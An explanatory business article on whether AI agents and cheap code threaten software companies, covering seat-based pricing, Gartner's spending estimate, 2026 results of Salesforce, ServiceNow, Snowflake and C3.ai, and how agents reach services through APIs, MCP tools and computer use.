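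Trust matters most where mistakes are expensive. *Fortune*'s writer had "yet to meet a leader" keen to hand payroll or company security to a language model. Compliance offers similar protection, backed by law, because a hospital or a bank may need software that has passed particular checks. A new rival has to pass them too, and so does a customer that builds its own software. Trust and compliance offer less protection against a large AI laboratory, which can afford the lawyers and is already well known.

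Network effects make a product more useful as more people join it. A company could build an excellent copy of the messaging program it shares with its suppliers, but the suppliers wouldn't be on it. Bustamante lists network effects among the defences that survive, along with data that nobody else has, legal requirements, a role in the customer's payments and being the system of record.

Switching costs are the time and money it takes a customer to leave a software supplier. The bank Julius Baer argued in *AI puts new pressure on software stocks* that these remain high for large companies, partly because they have to retrain their staff. AI agents seem likely to weaken that protection for software companies, because agents can help move the data, and if they do most of the work in a program, there are fewer staff to retrain.

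None of these defences stops a customer from cancelling seats it no longer needs. A hospital may be unable to do without its record system and still want 400 fewer logins. The only protection is to charge for something other than seats, so pricing matters a great deal even for companies that no one could copy.

Companies that sell a thin layer of software have the fewest defences. The Biggish reports that people in Silicon Valley thought the most exposed companies were those that "sit on top of the work", such as Adobe, Zendesk and Smartsheet. BCG is less pessimistic and thinks that very few companies, mostly makers of niche tools for general tasks, could end up worthless. It places most established software companies in a "messy middle", where existing revenue is durable but growth is threatened, and expects sellers of security and infrastructure to benefit. BCG earns money by advising companies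 in the middle, so it has an incentive to tell them that they are in danger but can still be saved.

### The case that software companies will gain

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, thinks most of these fears are wrong. The press calls the feared collapse of software companies the "SaaSpocalypse". Moore (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the SaaSpocalypse is 'crazy nonsense'*, reports Benioff's comments at Dreamforce, Salesforce's September conference, where Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined him on stage. Huang said that AI "is going to make the software so much better".

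Benioff mainly argues that AI tools are useless without the data that companies keep in platforms like his. Millward (2026), in *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026*, quotes him calling the change "an interface revolution", like the earlier moves to the web and to mobile phones. He expects people to keep using Salesforce, but through a new interface. The comparison isn't entirely comforting, since Salesforce grew by taking business from older sellers when software moved to the web.

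Huang had called the idea that AI would replace software tools "the most illogical thing in the world" at the Cisco summit in February, on the day Altman spoke there about AI workers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nvidia CEO Pushes Back Fear of AI Replacing Software Tools*. The Decoder's *The idea that AI will destroy software is "ridiculous"* recounts a thought experiment he later used to explain why. In it, a very capable robot that needed to heat food would read the manual and use the microwave in the kitchen rather than learn to beam microwaves out of its fingers.

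This is a good argument that software will survive, but a weaker one that software companies will earn more, because a household doesn't buy a second microwave when a robot starts using the first. Huang's stronger point, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), is that company databases built for people will soon have "a whole bunch of agents banging on" them, much faster than people could. A seller that charges for computing time will gain from this, while one that charges by the seat may get more work for its computers without more revenue. Huang benefits in both cases, since Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on.

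Other software executives expect agents to join human users. Dylan Field, the chief executive of the design company Figma, told investors that "humans will continue to use software and increasingly agents will, too", according to The Information's *Agent Toll Gates Software Companies Ponder How to Respond to AI Risks* (2026). Dan Rogers runs Asana, which makes software for organising work. In Business Insider's *OpenAI's COO says if you're bullish on AI, you can be bullish*, he argues that agents don't remove the problem of coordinating work, which "expands exponentially" when a company has thousands of agents. That could be true, but agents may also be better than people at keeping each other informed without a program like Asana's.

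According to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman on Codex 5.3, the Frontier platform* (2026), the software leaders Altman quoted on TBPN said that they have their users' trust and can generate software too. For example, The AI Corner reports that Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shop company Shopify, told Altman that somebody was going to build an AI-native version of Shopify, "and it's going to be me". Salesforce has also used its nearly 30 years of experience with customers' systems to create artificial training data for Koa, a model it built on Nvidia's technology (Albertson, 2026, *AI progress and responsibility*). A start-up would struggle to reproduce that experience, even with a good coding agent.

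Cheap code also lowers sellers' costs. BCG estimates that a software company that reorganises its work around AI could raise its operating profit by about 20 percent of revenue. For the seller in the pricing example, that would be worth $240,000 a year from the one customer, far more than the $96,000 it lost. But its rivals can make the same savings. When everyone's costs fall, competition usually passes much of the benefit to customers, and a seller keeps more of it only if it has something its rivals can't generate.

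These leaders have a strong reply to the threats from building and copying, but a weaker one to the loss of seats. Salesforce's own behaviour suggests that it knows this. Besides changing its prices, it has brought its sales and marketing workflows into ChatGPT and is exploring usage-based charges there, according to Liu.

### Gartner's estimate of the spending at risk

In July, Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology, estimated that AI agents could put at risk up to $234 billion of spending on business applications between then and 2030, roughly 20 percent of what companies will spend on SaaS of this kind. In what Gartner calls "agentic arbitrage", an agent completes a task across several programs, so people have less need to open any of them, and revenue no longer grows with the number of users.

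Gartner's figure depends largely on which spending it counts. *SaaSpocalypse* (2026), a March webinar from Gartner that already used the figure, describes it as spending on tasks that used to happen inside programs with screens. Gartner has not published the model or assumptions behind the figure, so outsiders can't check which tasks it included or how many it expects agents to take over.

It is unclear whether $234 billion is one year's spending or a total for several years, but a total is more likely. If it were one year's spending, the whole market would be worth about $1.17 trillion in 2030. That is hard to reconcile with an earlier forecast from Gartner (2025), whose best case implies about $1.5 trillion for all business applications in 2035.

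Gartner expects some of the "exposed" money to go to new companies and some to stay with established sellers whose agents replace their own older products. In its best case, the same 2025 forecast has agents bringing in more than $450 billion a year for software sellers by 2035. George Brocklehurst, the Gartner executive behind the July estimate, described the change as "less an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis" and expects SaaS to survive in a different form.

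He was more cautious about the agents themselves. Channel Dive reports his estimate that about 70 percent of them are ordinary products relabeled as agents, a practice called "agent-washing". He also expects software spending to grow by roughly 12 percent through 2030, presumably each year. At that rate, established sellers as a group could lose the entire exposed fifth of the market and still be about a quarter bigger in 2030 than in 2026. But a company that sells little more than an interface and per-user licenses could lose most of its business even as the industry grew.

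## What has happened to software companies since?

Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake, three of the best-known sellers of business software, all increased their revenue in 2026 while investors worried that AI would take their customers. Revenue at C3.ai, a much smaller company that sells AI applications, fell 29 percent in a year, but its sales were falling before Altman made his claims. Share prices moved much more than sales, and not always in the same direction.

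### The falls and recoveries of 2026

Investors were already nervous in January. ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as repairing a laptop or setting up a new employee's logins. On 28 January it forecast more revenue for the coming quarter than analysts had expected, but Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026) reported that the forecast failed to calm investors who feared AI would disrupt its business.

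The crash came around 3 February, after Anthropic released the add-ons for Claude Cowork. By mid-February investors were looking for other industries that AI might damage, and had started selling shares in real-estate services. The technology analyst Evans (2026) thought none of these "scare trades" made much sense. He expected AI to bring software companies more competition rather than end software.

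In *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, Henriques, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026) estimate that software companies lost about $2 trillion in market value over a year. The estimate comes from an article published on 10 February, so it leaves out any later gains or losses.

Confidence partly returned over the summer. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that ServiceNow's subscription revenue had grown 24.5 percent in a year, and its shares rose as much as 7 percent in after-hours trading. On 26 August, Salesforce raised its revenue forecast for the year by $200 million. By then, according to Henriques, pessimists had mostly stopped predicting the death of software companies and had a milder worry, that the companies would have to spend more to win customers and charge them less. Salesforce's shares were still about 20 percent down for the year and 40 percent below their peak.

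On 29 October ServiceNow's shares closed at $110.30, down from about $150 the day before. 吳 (2026), in *ServiceNow財測低於預期股價暴跌 近27%創紀錄跌幅拖累軟體股*, calls this the worst day in the company's history. The main cause was ServiceNow's forecast that one measure of its contracted revenue would grow by 18.5 percent, when analysts had expected 19.4 percent. Other software companies' shares fell too. Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*, reports that a fund tracking software shares was down 5 percent that morning, while one tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down only 0.5 percent.

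In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and then returned. On 2 December, Salesforce, Snowflake and C3.ai all published results after the market closed. Within hours, Salesforce's shares had fallen more than 10 percent and C3.ai's 16 percent, while Snowflake's had risen more than 10 percent. Before that evening, Snowflake's shares had gained 35 percent in 2026 and Salesforce's had lost about 27 percent.

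### What a share price can show

Expectations alone can move a share price a long way. A simple formula values a company at *D*/(*r* − *g*), where *D* is next year's profit, *r* is the yearly return investors want, and *g* is how fast they expect profit to grow from then on.

Suppose a software company will make a profit of $100 million next year, investors want a return of 10 percent, and they expect profit to grow by 5 percent a year. The company is worth $100 million divided by 0.05 (0.10 minus 0.05), or $2 billion. Then an AI laboratory releases a new agent, and investors lower their growth forecast to 3 percent. The value drops to $100 million divided by 0.07, or about $1.43 billion. The shares have fallen 29 percent, though the company's sales have not changed. If a one-off loss of customers had instead cut its profit by 2 percent, its value would have fallen by only 2 percent.

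The formula is crude because no company grows at a constant rate forever, but it explains how a forecast less than one percentage point below expectations could cost ServiceNow a quarter of its value. Investors presumably read the forecast as a hint about the next ten years.

Investors can also react to the same fear several times. Evans, who worked at an investment bank during the dot-com crash, remembers shares dropping 10 or 15 percent on a story, then dropping again six weeks later when a version of the same story came out. So three falls in a year are not three separate pieces of evidence that AI is hurting software companies.

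Some of the selling had little to do with software. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026) reports that on the day ServiceNow crashed, Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Marvell each lost about 13 percent, though neither is obviously hurt by code becoming cheaper to produce. The security company Fortinet lost 21 percent after it lowered its forecast for service revenue, even though investors had recently been buying security shares because companies that use agents need more protection.

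MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) lists other worries from late November, including turmoil at Nvidia, the financing of AI data centres, and possible closer political scrutiny after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections. These worries concern companies that build AI, and they partly conflict with the fear that AI will destroy software companies. If the AI laboratories ran short of money, Salesforce would face weaker competitors. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, hoped that decent results from Salesforce and Adobe would remind investors that not all of the technology sector depends on AI. Both fears can still hurt software shares at the same time, because investors who are frightened about technology often sell shares across the whole sector.

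### How to read the companies' results

The results in this table are for the quarter that ended on 31 October, or on 30 September for ServiceNow.

| Company | Revenue | Change in a year | Forecast | First share price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | $11.6 billion | +13% | Next quarter below expectations | Down over 10% |
| ServiceNow | $4.1 billion | +20.5% | Contract growth below expectations | Down 26.5% |
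| Snowflake | $1.74 billion | +43% | Next quarter above expectations | Up over 10% |
| C3.ai | $53 million | −29% | Full-year forecast withdrawn | Down 16% |

Revenue is slow to show whether customers are leaving, because many are tied to contracts. Analysts therefore also watch remaining performance obligations (RPO), which is revenue under existing contracts that the seller has not yet earned. The part due within 12 months is called current RPO (cRPO).

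Suppose the customer with 1,000 seats signs a three-year contract for $1.2 million a year. On the first day, the contract adds $3.6 million to the seller's RPO and $1.2 million to its cRPO. A year later, agents take over some of the work and 400 seats go unused. Neither measure reflects this, because the customer still owes the money. Its yearly payment drops to $720,000 only when it renews for 600 seats, two years after it stopped needing the others.

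Many contracts signed before February 2026 have not yet come up for renewal, so some seat losses could already be certain but not yet appear in any published figure. RPO can also rise because customers sign longer contracts, even if they don't spend more per year. When ServiceNow (2026) announced RPO of $29 billion in July, its chief executive, Bill McDermott, partly credited longer commitments from customers.

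Net revenue retention measures how existing customers' spending changes. It reacts faster when customers pay for usage, since they can cut back at any time. But it is an average, so it can hide the loss of some customers. Snowflake's latest figure is 129 percent, which it could have reached even if customers who made up a tenth of spending had left, provided the others had increased their spending by 43 percent.

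### Salesforce and ServiceNow

Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) attributes $470 million of Salesforce's quarterly revenue to Informatica, a data-management company Salesforce had acquired. Without Informatica, revenue grew by about 9 percent, the same rate that Salesforce (2025) reported for the quarter a year earlier. Growth without any acquisitions may have been slightly lower, because Salesforce also completed its purchase of the customer-service company Fin during the quarter. Still, Salesforce's underlying growth barely changed over a year in which AI agents improved greatly.

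Investors were more upset about the forecast. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that Salesforce expects revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion in the next quarter, when analysts had hoped for $12.34 billion. The middle of that range is only about 1 percent below their estimate. Much of the slowdown from 13 percent growth to a forecast 8 to 10 percent occurs because Informatica will now be in the previous year's figures too, so it will no longer inflate the growth rate.

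Salesforce's contracts are a little more worrying. 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026), which takes its figures from Salesforce's regulatory filing, gives cRPO of $33.6 billion, up 14 percent year on year, and total RPO of $65.3 billion, up 10 percent. Total RPO was $66.3 billion in July (Salesforce, 2026), so it fell by $1 billion in three months. It stayed roughly level over the same months of 2025.

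Benioff told analysts that Salesforce had extended its contracts "across all segments". Longer contracts should make total RPO grow faster than cRPO, but it grew more slowly. Both could be true if older contracts ran down faster than customers signed new ones. He also called the seats that customers buy for their employees "durable", but these totals don't show how many customers kept their seats.

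Salesforce's profits are hard to interpret. Its operating margin rose from 21.3 to 22.8 percent, but its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by a third to $1.5 billion. Net income fell 2.5 percent, yet earnings per share rose 13 percent because there were about 14 percent fewer shares, presumably because Salesforce had bought many back. The rise in earnings per share is therefore not evidence that AI has helped the business.

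ServiceNow's net income fell much further, by about 45 percent to $277 million. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* explains that profit missed expectations mainly because the company earned less interest and borrowed to buy Armis, a security company. A badly timed acquisition would hurt profits the same way without AI.

Growth in ServiceNow's contracts has slowed. In January the company expected its cRPO to grow by almost 23 percent. In the autumn it grew by 20.5 percent, and the forecast for the end of the year is 18.5 percent. Gina Mastantuono, the chief financial officer, gave two reasons. Some customers had renewed in the third quarter instead of the fourth. ServiceNow was also giving customers extra help with large AI projects and temporarily recording the income as professional services, which took about half a percentage point off subscription growth.

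Early renewals explain less of the slowdown than they seem to, because a contract signed in September still counts in December. They made the third quarter look better than it was without lowering the fourth-quarter figure. Growth did slow, though to a rate still higher than most companies'. Brian Schwartz, an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer, thought that ServiceNow's AI sales showed no damage from AI and advised clients to buy the stock after its fall. ServiceNow had raised its target for yearly AI contracts from $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion, roughly a ninth of its expected subscription revenue for the year.

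Moadel's comparison of ServiceNow's fourth-quarter revenue forecast with analysts' expectations probably made the news sound worse than it was. Moadel gives the forecast as $4.25 billion to $4.26 billion, against expectations of $4.36 billion. But 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026) gives $4.245 billion as the forecast for subscriptions alone. ServiceNow also earns money from services, so most or all of the $100 million gap may come from comparing subscription revenue with total revenue.

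### Snowflake and C3.ai

Snowflake stores and analyses companies' data and charges for the computing they use. Its product revenue grew 45 percent in the October quarter, compared with 29 percent a year earlier, and Liu notes that growth had sped up for four quarters in a row. The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year on its products rose 32 percent to 906. Net revenue retention rose from 126 to 129 percent in three months. If many customers were building their own substitutes, Snowflake's results are one of the places where the effect should have appeared, since customers don't have to keep using Snowflake at the same rate.

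Snowflake's product margin fell to 72.6 percent, but sales grew enough that gross profit on its products still rose by about 39 percent, calculated by multiplying revenue by margin for both years. 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reports that managers currently prioritize customer adoption of the AI products over margin. This is sustainable while sales grow this fast, but if growth slows, the company will still have the lower margin. Snowflake also remains unprofitable, with a net loss of $229 million for the quarter.

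Snowflake's contracts grew more slowly than its sales. 杨 (2026), in *Snowflake 2027财年Q3营收增长43%至17.4亿美元*, reports that its remaining performance obligations (RPO), the contracted revenue it has yet to recognize, rose 21 percent in a year to $9.57 billion, after growth of about 30 percent in the previous quarter. Analysts had expected $10.19 billion, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss*. Customers may be hesitating over long commitments because AI is changing so fast. But heavy users also use up their existing commitments sooner, so slower contract growth doesn't necessarily mean weaker demand.

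Agents that constantly query company databases are good for a seller like Snowflake. Huang predicted this when he talked about agents "banging on" databases, and Snowflake is the best evidence so far that he was right. It is weaker evidence about software companies in general, because few of them sell something that agents use so heavily, and Snowflake was already growing quickly before the recent agents arrived.

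C3.ai has done far worse. Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast* (2026) reports that subscription revenue fell 27.8 percent in the October quarter. C3.ai no longer sells its older platform and applications separately. Its main product is now C3 Code, an AI tool that builds business applications from plain-language descriptions. The company says the change makes its results harder to predict.

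The dates don't fit well with cheap code destroying C3 AI's business, although it looks like a perfect case. *C3.ai revenue seen falling 23% in fiscal 2026 before modest rebound* (Kataria and Kansal, 2026) reported in mid-January that revenue had already fallen 20 percent in the October 2025 quarter. It cited customers who were delaying purchases and taking longer to decide while they reconsidered their AI budgets. C3 AI (2025) reported revenue of $75.1 million for that quarter. Quarterly revenue then dropped to $52.4 million in July 2026 and has been roughly level since.

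The January forecasts were still too optimistic. Analysts had expected about $76 million for the following quarter and a modest rebound later. Conditions worsened in 2026, and better coding agents may be part of the reason. A customer who can describe an application to Claude or Codex has less reason to buy one from C3.ai. The company still has time to try something else, since it reported $651 million in cash and securities for July, enough to cover almost five years of adjusted operating losses at the October rate.

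### Evidence that customers have left

A falling total doesn't show why customers left. The strongest evidence for Altman's remark about software companies would be contracts that customers cancelled because they had built a substitute, or seats they dropped because AI agents did the work. Both parties usually keep such decisions private, and a seller that loses one customer and gains another reports only the net result.

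The best-known case of a company replacing purchased software predates Altman's claims. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that it was dropping Salesforce and Workday, a seller of personnel software. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained in March 2025 that Klarna had moved its data into its own system, built partly with other companies' tools, and had not replaced the software with an AI model, as many people had assumed. By then the new system had been in use for at least several months, but he doubted that all companies would do the same. Building it required a technology company's own engineers, and some of the money went to other software sellers.

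The first failures may be among companies that don't trade on the stock market. Evans cites a *Financial Times* report that private-equity firms, which buy whole companies to resell them, had invested up to $1 trillion in business-software companies in a decade, including $300 billion in 2025. After the February crash, all of those purchases looked expensive. These companies don't have to publish quarterly results, so outsiders may learn that one is in trouble only when it is sold or can't repay its loans.

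Buyers of software companies usually borrow part of the price. Suppose a private-equity firm paid $1 billion for a software company and borrowed $600 million of it. If the company's value falls by 30 percent, to $700 million, the firm has lost three quarters of its own $400 million, but a sale would still repay the lenders in full. The lenders lose money only if the value falls by more than 40 percent. Losses on loans are therefore a late sign of damage, and they can also occur because buyers paid too much when interest rates were low.

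Software companies can still sell for a lot of money. Between June and November, Salesforce agreed to pay $3.6 billion for Fin, about $5.6 billion for the marketing-software company Braze, and $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates customer service. These deals suggest that Salesforce would rather buy some of its AI products than make them all itself, even though writing code is now so cheap.

### Was the panic misguided?

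Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques argue that investors confused some of the winners from AI with the losers. Their main example is Salesforce. They argue that its data should become more valuable as AI models become cheap and interchangeable, because an agent still needs years of customer history to close a sale and somewhere to record the contract. Pessimists, by contrast, expected AI models to deal with customers from beginning to end and reduce Salesforce to a passive database that agents occasionally look things up in.

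Their best evidence that this is already happening is Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Its annual recurring revenue went from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of launch. They also mention that Salesforce processed more than 216 trillion customer records in a year, but this is much less persuasive because seat fees don't rise with the number of records.

The results since August support part of the argument. Salesforce's revenue kept growing and its operating margin rose, which would be strange if its product were becoming obsolete. Snowflake's results fit the point about data even better. But Agentforce accounts for only about 3 percent of the roughly $46 billion in revenue Salesforce expects this year. Its growth adds roughly two percentage points to Salesforce's annual revenue growth. Underlying growth was about 9 percent, so the rest of the company grew by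 only about 7 percent. Some customers may be paying for agents with money they would otherwise have spent on seats.

The essay also calls the milder worry about higher costs and weaker pricing power "still incorrect", which was too confident. Salesforce's higher margin counts against that worry, but Snowflake's lower one supports it, and multiyear contracts can hide weaker pricing power for a long time. The essay predicts greater profitability in the long term, which three months of results can't confirm.

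Share prices have gone against them so far. Salesforce was down about 20 percent for the year when they wrote and about 27 percent by early December. IBM, another of their misunderstood winners, fell 25 percent on a single day in July, its worst day since 1987, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *SERVICENOW股价大跌22%，创2016年以来最大盘中跌幅* (2026). But if the February crash was weak evidence of lost customers, the later falls don't prove them wrong.

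Their case is also narrower than the title suggests. They defend three companies, including the travel-booking group Booking Holdings, and accept that "the list of companies that look vulnerable is a long one". Altman could have agreed with most of their case, since he said AI would be bad for "some software companies" and that many others offered something different.

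## What does it mean that every company is an API company?

Altman's claim that every company is an API company is already true in a technical sense. AI agents can operate an ordinary website much as a person does, so a program can order a taxi or change a sales record even if the company never built an API. But an API also comes with documentation, set permissions and some assurance that it will work the same way next month. If agents simply use a company's website, the company has promised none of this, and it may earn less from customers who stop visiting the site themselves.

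### Three routes to the same record

Suppose a salesperson whose employer uses Salesforce asks an agent to move a deal's expected closing date from 20 December to 15 January.

If the agent uses the official API, it sends Salesforce's computers a short message with the deal's ID number, the field's name and the new date, along with a digital key that proves it has permission. Salesforce checks the key, changes the record and sends back a confirmation or an error code. This leaves almost no room for misunderstanding, but a programmer or a coding agent first has to read the documentation and write the code that sends the message.

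MCP (Model Context Protocol) removes much of that preparation. It is an open standard that lets agents find and call a service's tools. The service gives the agent a list of tools, each with a plain-language description, and the agent picks one and fills in the inputs.

A long list of tools gives an agent a lot to read. If Salesforce offered 4,000 tools and each description took 150 tokens (the chunks of text that models read), an agent would have to read 600,000 tokens before it could change one date. Salesforce's *Announcing the Headless 360 MCP Server Beta* (2026) describes offering only four tools instead. The agent uses one to search for actions that match the request, another to get exact instructions for the action it chooses, and a third to carry it out. The fourth carries out only actions that read data.

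Computer use lets an agent operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, without any help from Salesforce. The agent receives a picture of the screen, decides where to click or type, then looks at a new picture. To change the date, it searches for the customer, opens the deal, clicks "Edit", types the date, saves, and checks that the new date appears. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) explains that this appeals to developers because they no longer have to build a separate API connection for every application.

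An agent can also write its own code to reach a service, which is how The Decoder understood Altman. When a person clicks "Save", the web page sends a message to the company's computers. An agent can study that message and write code that sends the same one. This is faster than clicking, but the company can change the message's format at any time without notice.

The estimates below are rough and apply to a small change like this one.

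| | Official API | MCP tool | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under a second, once the code exists | Several seconds | Often a minute or more |
| Cost | Almost nothing | A few calls to a model | A call to a model for nearly every click |
| Typical error | A mistake in the code, repeated every time | The wrong tool or wrong details | A wrong click or an unsaved change |
| Permissions | Whatever the key allows | The user's own, plus limits on each tool | Everything the user can see and click |
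| If the service changes | The code fails with an error, usually after a warning | The agent reads the new description | The agent has to find its way again, and may fail unnoticed |

On Salesforce's MCP server, an agent acts as the user and can't do anything the user couldn't. The log also records the agent's actions as the user's, so if the agent moves the wrong deal, the salesperson seems to have done it. Most programs that connect agents to MCP tools can at least ask for approval before each action. An agent that uses the website usually has access to the whole account, so one that only needs to change a date might also be able to export the customer list.

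### How reliable is computer use?

Computer use already works most of the time on short tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) notes that the model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on an established test whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. That isn't good enough for work that nobody checks. If 200 salespeople each asked for five changes a day, an agent with that success rate would get 165 of the 1,000 changes wrong, and one with a 99 percent success rate would still get ten wrong.

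The researchers built a harder benchmark of 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old company website. It has to find the right amount on messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task halfway through. When the benchmark came out in June, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but it fully completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks. Its average score with partial credit was 54.8 percent.

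The agents forgot conditions they had read earlier, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Clicking rarely caused problems. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

Long tasks are much harder because the chances of error at each step add up. Tasks in the benchmark have about 27 scored checkpoints on average. If an agent had a 97 percent chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it would pass all 27 only 44 percent of the time. At 99 percent per checkpoint, it would pass them all 76 percent of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, since an agent that misreads a receipt will get several later steps wrong too. But a small improvement at each step can still greatly increase the chance of completing the whole task.

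The June results are already out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its September model scored 72.6 percent on the same benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes. These scores may include partial credit, so they don't establish that full completion has more than tripled since June. The times suggest that Astra is now faster than a person on many of these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its November models are better still at using computers.

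Agents probably do worse on real websites than these scores suggest. The benchmark uses purpose-built versions of 31 web services, partly because live sites change their layouts and block automated visitors. The companies that Altman says are API companies "whether they want to be or not" might do both.

Some software sellers are helping agents use their screens. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with Ironclad, which makes contract management software. The two companies are turning difficult contract work into training tasks to teach models to follow a company's rules, carry out long procedures and check the result. *OSWorld 2.0* found weaknesses in similar skills.

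### How sellers have opened up

Salesforce and ServiceNow have made the largest public moves towards deliberately becoming API companies. Salesforce announced Headless 360 on 15 April at its developer conference, according to PPC Land's *Salesforce Headless 360 kills the browser and opens everything to AI agents*. People and programs can use "headless" software without opening its own screens. A month before the announcement, Salesforce co-founder Parker Harris had asked, "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?"

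Salesforce was premature in announcing that everything on its platform "is now an API, MCP tool, or CLI command" (a CLI command is a text instruction from a person or program). In July, it was still using an internal tool to find features that had no API and generate the missing ones. The test version of its new MCP server started with roughly 100 skills, mostly for administrators, and thousands more were on the way. Salesforce hadn't finished even though it wanted to be an API company, already had many APIs and employed many engineers.

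ServiceNow followed on 5 May with Action Fabric, which lets outside agents run the procedures that customers have built on its platform. *ServiceNow opens its full system of action to every AI Agent* (Panchbhai, 2026) describes a hypothetical product manager who changes jobs within a company and can't open half the tools she needs. She asks Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which checks ServiceNow and lists five missing permissions. She removes one she doesn't need, and ServiceNow sends the other four requests to the people who can approve them. Without such an agent, getting this kind of access takes several forms and a week of reminders.

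On 2 December, Salesforce (2026) and OpenAI announced ChatGPTforce, which brings Salesforce into ChatGPT. A salesperson can update records by voice, prepare for meetings or draw up a quote without opening Salesforce. OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, can watch important accounts and revise a briefing if a customer reports a serious problem. Employees can also message dots in Slack and add them to channels, which partly answers Altman's question in February, when he wondered whether AIs might need their own Slack accounts.

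In the announcement, West Monroe, a consulting firm, says it saves more than 13,000 hours a year by automating its weekly reports this way. A customer's testimonial in a press release is weak evidence, and the figure leaves out the time people spend checking the reports.

In an earlier disagreement about who would control business software, OpenAI pictured systems of record as a bottom layer that users don't see. ChatGPTforce rather resembles that arrangement, and Salesforce now describes itself as "the infrastructure powering every action". But Salesforce has kept some independence. Wheatley points out that it had already built similar connections to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, so a customer can change assistants and keep Salesforce. Salesforce also owns Slack, where it still controls the user interface.

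Both companies chose to open up, so they are poor evidence that agents can force a company to open up. They may have acted partly because agents would otherwise have used their products through the screens, where a seller can't easily control what agents do or charge for it. Techzine's *The UI is dead, long live the agent* gives a more positive reason. If agents do the work, customers pay for the procedures, data and controls behind the screens instead of the screens themselves, and sellers like ServiceNow have spent years building those procedures, data and controls.

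### Why sellers give agents fixed workflows

A workflow is a series of steps that software carries out in a set order. An agent that calls a workflow decides that the job needs doing, but not how it is done. ServiceNow's password reset, for example, follows the same steps whether a person starts it on the website or Claude starts it from a conversation.

Salesforce admits that agents are "probabilistic, not deterministic", so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. In Techzine's example, a customer disputes a fraudulent card payment. The bank has to take several actions in different financial systems, and they need to be the same every time. If a model works out the steps afresh for each customer, it may leave one out.

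If the job has six steps and the agent has a 98 percent chance of getting each one right, it will get all six right about 89 percent of the time. If it calls a tested workflow instead, it only has to choose the right workflow and identify the right payment. If it does that correctly 98 percent of the time, the failure rate falls from 11 percent to about 2 percent. The bank can also test the workflow in advance, which it can't do for steps the agent doesn't choose until the customer calls.

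A mistake in a fixed workflow affects every customer, and the workflow can't handle a case its designers never thought of, such as a thief who has taken both the card and the phone that receives the security codes. An agent may be better at noticing something unusual and passing the case to a person. It therefore makes sense to let the agent interpret the request and let ordinary software move the money. SAP, a large German seller of business software, makes outside agents go through its own AI assistant to get the full benefit of its data, so the result also depends on a second model's judgement.

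### What the owner loses

A ride-hailing company could lose direct contact with its customers, like the seller of the dental practice's booking program. If a customer tells an AI assistant to get her to the airport by nine, she may see only a price and an arrival time, with no advertisements, no offer of a more expensive car and little sign of which company is driving her.

The company also learns less about her. It knows that she took the ride, but not that she hesitated over the price or that a rival was two minutes further away. The assistant may record both, and that information is valuable to its developer when negotiating fees with ride companies or selling advertising.

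ChatGPTforce shows how some of this data could reach the assistant's owner. Businesses can use Salesforce's software to send OpenAI information about customers' purchases, including those made offline, to make advertisements in ChatGPT work better. Salesforce also plans to let them choose audiences by interests, purchase history and behaviour. A shop may be glad to do this if it brings in customers, but it will be paying to reach people who might once have come to its website directly, and giving OpenAI data that makes ChatGPT a better place to advertise.

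ServiceNow is in a stronger position because the work still happens on its platform. Panchbhai says that every action an agent takes there produces data that feeds ServiceNow's analysis tools, which should help customers see where their procedures get stuck. ServiceNow still won't see the rest of the conversation, which may include the employee's complaints about ServiceNow.

### What the owner can gain

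An assistant can also bring in customers who would never have opened the app, and enough of them could make up for the losses. Suppose a ride company earns $3 on each ride in its own app, $2.50 from the fare and $0.50 from advertising. If 40 of every 100 rides move to an assistant that shows none of the company's ads and charges it $0.50 per booking, the company earns $2 on each of those 40, and its total falls from $300 to $260. It would need 20 extra rides through the assistant to recover the $40.

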